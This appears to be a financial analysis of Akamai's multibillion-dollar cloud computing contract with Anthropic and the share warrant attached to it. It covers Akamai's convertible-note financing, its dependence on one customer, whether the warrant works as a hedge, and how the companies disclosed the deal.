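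Akamai has much more to lose from a late data center than from the warrant. A price cut equal to the first tranche's estimated value would reduce each payment by about 2%, and the return would still be a little over 12%.

Problems with supplies and with other companies' data centers delayed two of Akamai's earlier large cloud deals this autumn, pushing $30 million of revenue into 2027. McGowan said the problems were resolved and would neither trigger penalties nor reduce the contracts' total revenue. Leighton compared them to the last small jobs on a building site, and said the 2027 forecast allows for further delays. This is fairly reassuring about the $30 million, but the September contract is more than six times as large as any Akamai had signed before, and the company has yet to show that it can deliver one of that size on time.

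### Where the money comes from

At the end of March, Akamai had about $1.7 billion in cash and marketable securities and a $1 billion line of credit, according to VectorShift's summary of its first-quarter results. Together they would have covered less than half of the $5.5 billion. In May, soon after the first Anthropic order, Akamai sold convertible notes to raise more money.

Akamai (2026) announced two issues of convertible notes of $1.5 billion each, due in May 2030 and May 2032, with an option for the banks to take another $500 million. The notes pay no regular interest. Lenders accepted that because they gain if Akamai's stock rises above the conversion price, which is $201.41 for the 2030 notes and $190.81 for the 2032 notes.

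Akamai expected to keep about $2.96 billion after fees, or $3.45 billion if the banks used the whole option. It planned to spend $350 million of this on its own shares, about $203 million on protection against dilution, and most of the rest on building cloud capacity. By the end of June, Akamai had $4.6 billion in cash and securities.

Akamai is now spending that money quickly. Its capital expenditure rose from $206 million in the first quarter to $464 million in the third, and it forecasts that fourth-quarter spending will be more than twice its expected revenue for that quarter. For all of 2026, it forecasts capital expenditure of $3.46 billion to $3.66 billion, or about 80% of revenue.

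McGowan said existing cash and cash from operations should pay for convertible notes that mature in 2027 and most of the expansion through 2028. Akamai may add some financing. It can't count on Anthropic's exercise payment, because Anthropic has good reason to wait until 2033, long after the construction bills are due.

Akamai could borrow more, but probably on worse terms than in May. The credit line would cover less than a fifth of the $5.5 billion. The company already had about $7.6 billion of convertible notes on its books in June, and its market value on November 5 was only $11.2 billion. The lower share price also makes new convertible notes less attractive. In May, Akamai set the conversion price of the 2032 notes 35% above a share price of $141.34. The same premium on the November 5 share price would have given a conversion price of about $105, which is below Anthropic's exercise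 price.

Akamai will also need cash to repay the May notes during the Anthropic contract, at least $1.5 billion in 2030 and another $1.5 billion in 2032. Even if lenders convert, Akamai must repay the original loan in cash and can use stock only for the amount above it. It will depend partly on Anthropic's payments for that cash. If another company bought Akamai, lenders could generally demand immediate repayment.

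### The warrants Akamai sold to banks

Akamai also sold warrants to banks when it issued the notes in May. Those warrants are unrelated to Anthropic, and Akamai sold them to lower the cost of protecting itself against dilution.

To protect itself, Akamai bought options from the banks that pay out when the stock rises above the notes' conversion price, which offsets what it would owe the lenders. It also sold the banks warrants on the same number of shares, normally at a higher exercise price, and used the proceeds to cover part of the options' cost. The $203 million is the net cost.

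Suppose the conversion price is $200 and the banks' warrants have an exercise price of $280. If the stock reaches $250, Akamai owes the lenders $50 a share beyond the original loan, and the banks pay Akamai $50. If the stock reaches $300, Akamai owes the lenders $100 and collects $100 from the banks, but owes the banks $20 on their warrants. The arrangement protects Akamai's shareholders fully up to $280 and partly above that price.

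The banks' warrants cover about 15.3 million shares, not counting the extra notes. That is twice as many as Anthropic's warrant covers, but the banks profit only if the stock rises much further. Unlike Anthropic, they paid cash for their warrants and do not have to buy any computing to earn them.

The warrant's terms look less favorable to Akamai when compared with its purchases of its own stock in May, when it planned to buy about 2.5 million shares at $141.34 each. If Anthropic exercises the first tranche, Akamai will sell it the equivalent of 3.1 million shares for $30 less per share.

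### Dependence on one customer

Akamai counts more than $14 billion of multi-year cloud commitments from 2026. Anthropic's two orders make up $13.4 billion, or about 93%, of that total. They will bring in an average of $1.9 billion a year, more than a quarter of the roughly $7 billion in total revenue that Akamai expects in 2028. The September contract alone would pay more each year than the whole delivery business earns now.

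Akamai's delivery business helps explain why it accepted such dependence on Anthropic. The Next Web pointed out in May that delivery contracts are short and prices keep falling, whereas Anthropic had committed for seven years. Delivery revenue fell 7% in the first quarter, 6% in the second and 3% in the third. Management now describes delivery as stabilizing, although Wallace reports that management still expects a mid-single-digit decline for the year. Security is growing by only 9% or 10% a year, which would not have taken Akamai to $7 billion by 2028.

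Akamai is trading the slow decline of a business with many customers for a small chance of a sudden loss. If Anthropic stopped paying in 2030, Akamai would still own the processors and memory, which are ordinary enough for other cloud customers to use. But its cloud business earned only $109 million from all customers in the third quarter. Filling that much empty capacity could take years, and Akamai would still owe money to its lenders and for data center space.

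The warrant offers little protection against such a loss, because any shares Akamai took back over unpaid bills would be worth little if its stock had collapsed along with the contract. The price adjustment and Anthropic's financial health matter far more.

### The third quarter and the argument among investors

Akamai's third-quarter results show the costs of expansion coming before the returns. Total revenue rose 6% to $1.122 billion. Cloud revenue grew 34%, or about $28 million, from the $81 million that Akamai (2025) reported a year earlier. Security revenue grew by more, about $51 million. Earnings per share fell from $0.97 to $0.77 under standard accounting (GAAP) and fell 5% to $1.77 on the non-GAAP measure the company prefers.

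Margins will probably get worse before they improve. McGowan said they could be lowest in the first half of 2027, about one percentage point below today's, because data center costs begin before the revenue does. Lease accounting will add one or two points of pressure next year without using any cash. If the large contracts then reach their expected 30% operating margin, they will be more profitable than Akamai as a whole, which had a 25% margin in the third quarter.

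Optimists stress the growth. *아카마이 ② CDN에서 AI 인프라로…성장 경로 재평가 나선 월가* (김, 2026), a Korean report on Wall Street's reassessment of Akamai, quotes a description of the deal as a "game-changing" contract. The forecasts are unusual for Akamai. The company expects revenue to grow 17% to 22% in 2027, and passing $7 billion in 2028 would then require further growth of at least 29%.

The main objection to the deal is the capital it requires. Nordqvist argues that investors can't judge the deal by the contract's size alone and should watch whether building costs outweigh the returns. An expected return of 13% leaves some room for mistakes, but a year's delay could use up much of it.

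Analysts had become more cautious by late October. Wallace reports that Piper Sandler cut its price target from $158 to $120 on October 21 but still rated the stock "overweight", meaning investors should own more of it than usual.

The drop in Akamai's share price by November does not prove the deal was a mistake, because the November forecasts also covered security, delivery and the delayed contracts. Management was also fairly cautious in November. It left the $9 billion option and other multibillion-dollar deals out of its plans, and is preparing spare capacity only for deals of several hundred million dollars.

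## What the warrant means for Anthropic

*Akamai Stock Jumps on $1.8 billion AI Deal with Anthropic* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $1.8 billion order in May sent Akamai's shares up 26% in a day, to $148. That added about $4.4 billion to Akamai's market value, more than twice the size of the order. Anthropic owned no Akamai stock, so it gained nothing from the rise. The September warrant gives Anthropic part of any future rise above $111.33 a share, including rises that its own orders cause.

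### A share in the value of its own orders

If Anthropic places all $9 billion of further orders and exercises the full warrant with Akamai's stock at $200, it will gain $686 million. Its $20.6 billion of computing would then cost it about $19.9 billion, or 3.3% less.

Only a small part of such a gain would come from Anthropic's own purchases. A contract adds to a supplier's value only to the extent that its return exceeds what investors require for the risk. Akamai expects a return of about 13% a year on its large cloud contracts. In a simplified version of the contract, Akamai would spend $5.5 billion now and receive $1.24 billion at the end of each of the next seven years. If investors require 9%, those payments are worth $6.26 billion today. The contract would then add about $760 million, or $5 a share, to Akamai's value. That would raise the value of the first tranche by $16 million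 and the value of the whole warrant by $41 million.

The 9% is an assumption, and investors may also take an Anthropic order as a sign that other AI companies will buy from Akamai. That could explain why the stock jumped by much more than $5 in both May and September. But by November the stock had lost all of its September gain. To make a large, lasting profit on the warrant, Anthropic needs Akamai to do well with other customers too.

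### Whether the warrant is a hedge

A hedge is an asset a company holds because it gains value when the company's costs rise or its business suffers. An airline might buy oil contracts that make money when fuel becomes more expensive. Anthropic's warrant would be a hedge if Akamai's shares tended to rise when Anthropic had to pay more for computing.

| What happens | Effect on Anthropic | Likely effect on Akamai's shares |
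|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity becomes scarcer | Pays more for new capacity | Rise |
| Memory and other parts become more expensive | May pay Akamai more | Unclear |
| Akamai delivers late | Has to find capacity elsewhere | Fall |
| Demand for Claude drops | Earns less but still owes its suppliers | Fall |
| Akamai's security business booms | Little or none | Rise |

The warrant works as a hedge only in the first case. Anthropic is exposed to a shortage. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said costs "significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also rents capacity from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company will be able to end those agreements on 90 days' notice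 from early 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*), and Anthropic might then have to replace the capacity at the market price.

The warrant is much too small to cover such costs. A 10% increase in the price of that short-term computing would cost Anthropic $500 million a quarter. For the warrant to offset a single quarter's increase, Akamai's stock would have to reach about $176 if the whole warrant had vested, or $273 if only the first tranche had.

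The Akamai contract is better protection than the warrant, because it commits Akamai to supply capacity for seven years on agreed terms. If the market price of similar capacity rose by 10%, the contract would save Anthropic about $166 million a year, which is what the entire first tranche was worth in September. Anthropic is still exposed to the price of parts, because the contract price adjusts for it. The warrant probably would not offset an increase, because the adjustment only preserves Akamai's margins and is unlikely to raise its share price much.

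A drop in demand is the most serious case. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending regardless of how much its models are used, while many of its customers can cut back or quit with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue still to come under signed customer contracts, which is less than it has since promised to Akamai alone.

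If Claude's sales collapsed, Anthropic would still owe Akamai an average of $1.66 billion a year. Akamai's investors would worry about whether Anthropic could pay, and the stock would probably fall, leaving the warrant worth little when Anthropic most needed money. The warrant is most likely to be valuable when the AI business is growing fast, and Anthropic will probably be doing well then anyway.

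### The sums in proportion

Anthropic could easily afford to exercise the warrant. Mowshowitz calculates from the company's October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to Williams (*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026).

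Anthropic has since raised more by listing on the stock market. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*). As of the day before, it planned to sell 801 million shares (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*), which would bring in about $66.5 billion before fees at that price.

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | $862 million as a percentage |
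|---|---|---|
| Cash on hand, from the October filing | About $131 billion | 0.7% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 5.1% |
| Payments due in the year to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | 1.2% |
| All future spending commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.1% |

The full exercise price is less than five days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic would need the money only briefly if it sold the shares soon after exercising. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is therefore no obstacle, especially as $2.0 billion of its costs were non-cash charges for a donation-matching program.

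Gains and losses on the warrant would hardly show in Anthropic's accounts either. In the first nine months of 2026, the company recorded a $94.3 billion charge because its own rising value had made its convertible notes, all held by Amazon, worth more. Had the warrant's first tranche vested, it would have caused a $122 million loss this autumn, about a thousandth of that charge.

The $895.4 billion comes from the amended registration statement of November 2, and almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure. Coverage of the October version gave totals from $542 billion to about $800 billion, because Anthropic had left the overall figure blank and writers added up different parts of the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the November figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing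 payments.

Akamai's $11.6 billion is 1.3% of the $895.4 billion total. The total probably includes it, since the companies signed the orders on September 18 and the total covers contracts in force on September 30 as well as later ones. Anthropic expects to spend nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions such as financing (AdValorem, *Anthropic’s Amended S-1*, 2026).

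These commitments are Anthropic's main financial risk. The $69.8 billion due by September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Akamai will probably receive little or none of it, because it does not expect to begin service on the September orders until late 2027. If Akamai's stock rose to twice the exercise price, Anthropic would gain $862 million on the whole warrant, equal to about four and a half days of those payments.

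### What Anthropic has disclosed

The version of Anthropic's prospectus filed on November 10 does not name Akamai, but Akamai named Anthropic in its Form 8-K and its quarterly report. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared that version with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and landlords, and counted 18 relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. Investors reading that version would not have learned that Anthropic has a right to buy about 5% of Akamai, although an accounting note could include the warrant without naming it. Anthropic filed another amendment on November 17 and the final prospectus on November 19.

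The difference in size between the companies is the likely reason. The contract's average yearly value equals 39% of Akamai's revenue, and Akamai called the agreement "no longer immaterial in amount or significance to the Company". Anthropic, by contrast, has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $121 billion to Google. Companies have to disclose what would matter to their investors, and Anthropic may have decided that Akamai's contract was too small to matter to its investors. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that outsiders can't see how a company makes that judgment.

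Cape Fear Advisors also list a second warrant, valued at $1.128 billion and connected with a company that leases something to Anthropic. The filing withholds the issuer's name. Anthropic presumably holds this warrant, because it would have no reason to hide the issuer's name if it had issued the warrant itself, but Cape Fear Advisors do not say so.

The second warrant, valued at $1.128 billion, can't be the Akamai warrant. A right to buy a share is never worth more than the share, and $1.128 billion divided by the 7,741,020 shares in the Akamai warrant is about $146 a share. Akamai's stock was at about $135 even after its 22% jump on the evening of September 24. If Anthropic does hold the second warrant, it is the company's largest known right to a supplier's stock, worth well over twice as much as the Akamai warrant.

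Anthropic has made no reported public statement about the Akamai deal. It declined to comment in May, and Novaknown notes that neither Akamai's September announcement nor The Next Web's report quoted it. Part of the reason may be that companies preparing to sell shares to the public have to be careful about what they say outside the prospectus. Leighton's explanation that the warrant brings the companies together is therefore only Akamai's account, and Anthropic may simply have wanted a lower price.

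### Influence over Akamai

Anthropic can influence Akamai far more as a customer than it could as a shareholder. If it wanted Akamai to finish Anthropic's servers before another cloud customer's, it could make its next $3 billion order depend on that. It would have no vote on the matter, and Akamai's shareholders don't usually vote on such decisions anyway.

Akamai would have good reason to listen to Anthropic, which accounts for about 93% of the cloud commitments Akamai has signed this year. Akamai will need some of that money to repay its lenders. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's landlords, who can finance their buildings because Anthropic has promised to pay for them. Anthropic can ask for a lot before it signs with suppliers that depend on its commitments in this way.

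Anthropic has less leverage now that it has committed to the $11.6 billion, because it can't threaten to withdraw the money without a reason that the contract allows. Leaving would also be disruptive once its software runs on Akamai's machines. Its remaining leverage is the further $9 billion, which it can still offer or withhold, but Akamai has left that money out of its plans.

The stake adds almost nothing to Anthropic's influence over Akamai. Even with ordinary voting rights, 5% of the shares would not let Anthropic choose directors or block a merger. Its right to end the contract if a direct competitor takes over Akamai has a much stronger influence on who might buy the company.

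Akamai's Series B shares work in nearly the same way as Anthropic's own Class N stock, which Anthropic says belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". Class N stock has no votes and generally becomes voting stock only when the owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Both companies seem to have wanted a partner to share in the profits without having a say in running the company.

### Whether the stake could bias its purchasing

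A company that owns part of a supplier may be tempted to buy from it even when a rival's offer is better, because a large order can raise the supplier's share price. If Anthropic had already held a vested first tranche, with the stock well above the exercise price, a rise like the one in May would have been worth up to $95 million to it. That is equivalent to a discount of about 5% on the $1.8 billion order that set off the rise, which could decide a close contest between two suppliers.

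But Anthropic couldn't count on such a jump. The September order was more than six times as large, yet it raised the stock by less in dollars, and the rise didn't last. To keep the profit, Anthropic would have to exercise the warrant and sell the shares before the price fell back, giving up any later gains. It would also be committed to the worse supplier for years.

Anthropic's other purchases also suggest that the bias would be small. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to move work between different AI chips and cloud providers. Anthropic says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. The software may not cover the ordinary processors it rents from Akamai, but Anthropic has invested in being able to switch suppliers and is unlikely to give that up for a few tens of millions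 of dollars.

If ownership distorts Anthropic's choices, Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a more likely cause than Anthropic's right to buy Akamai stock. Amazon values its stake at $238.7 billion, more than 500 times the September formula value of the whole Akamai warrant.

Anthropic also has an alternative to Akamai in Anthropic Direct, a program under which it leases computing equipment in data centers that partners build and run for it. It expects the program to take a growing share of its spending. The five-year leases Forlini describes come to $125.2 billion in rent, almost 14 times the $9 billion that Anthropic might still spend with Akamai. When Anthropic considers a further $3 billion order, it will be able to compare Akamai's price with the cost of expanding its own program.
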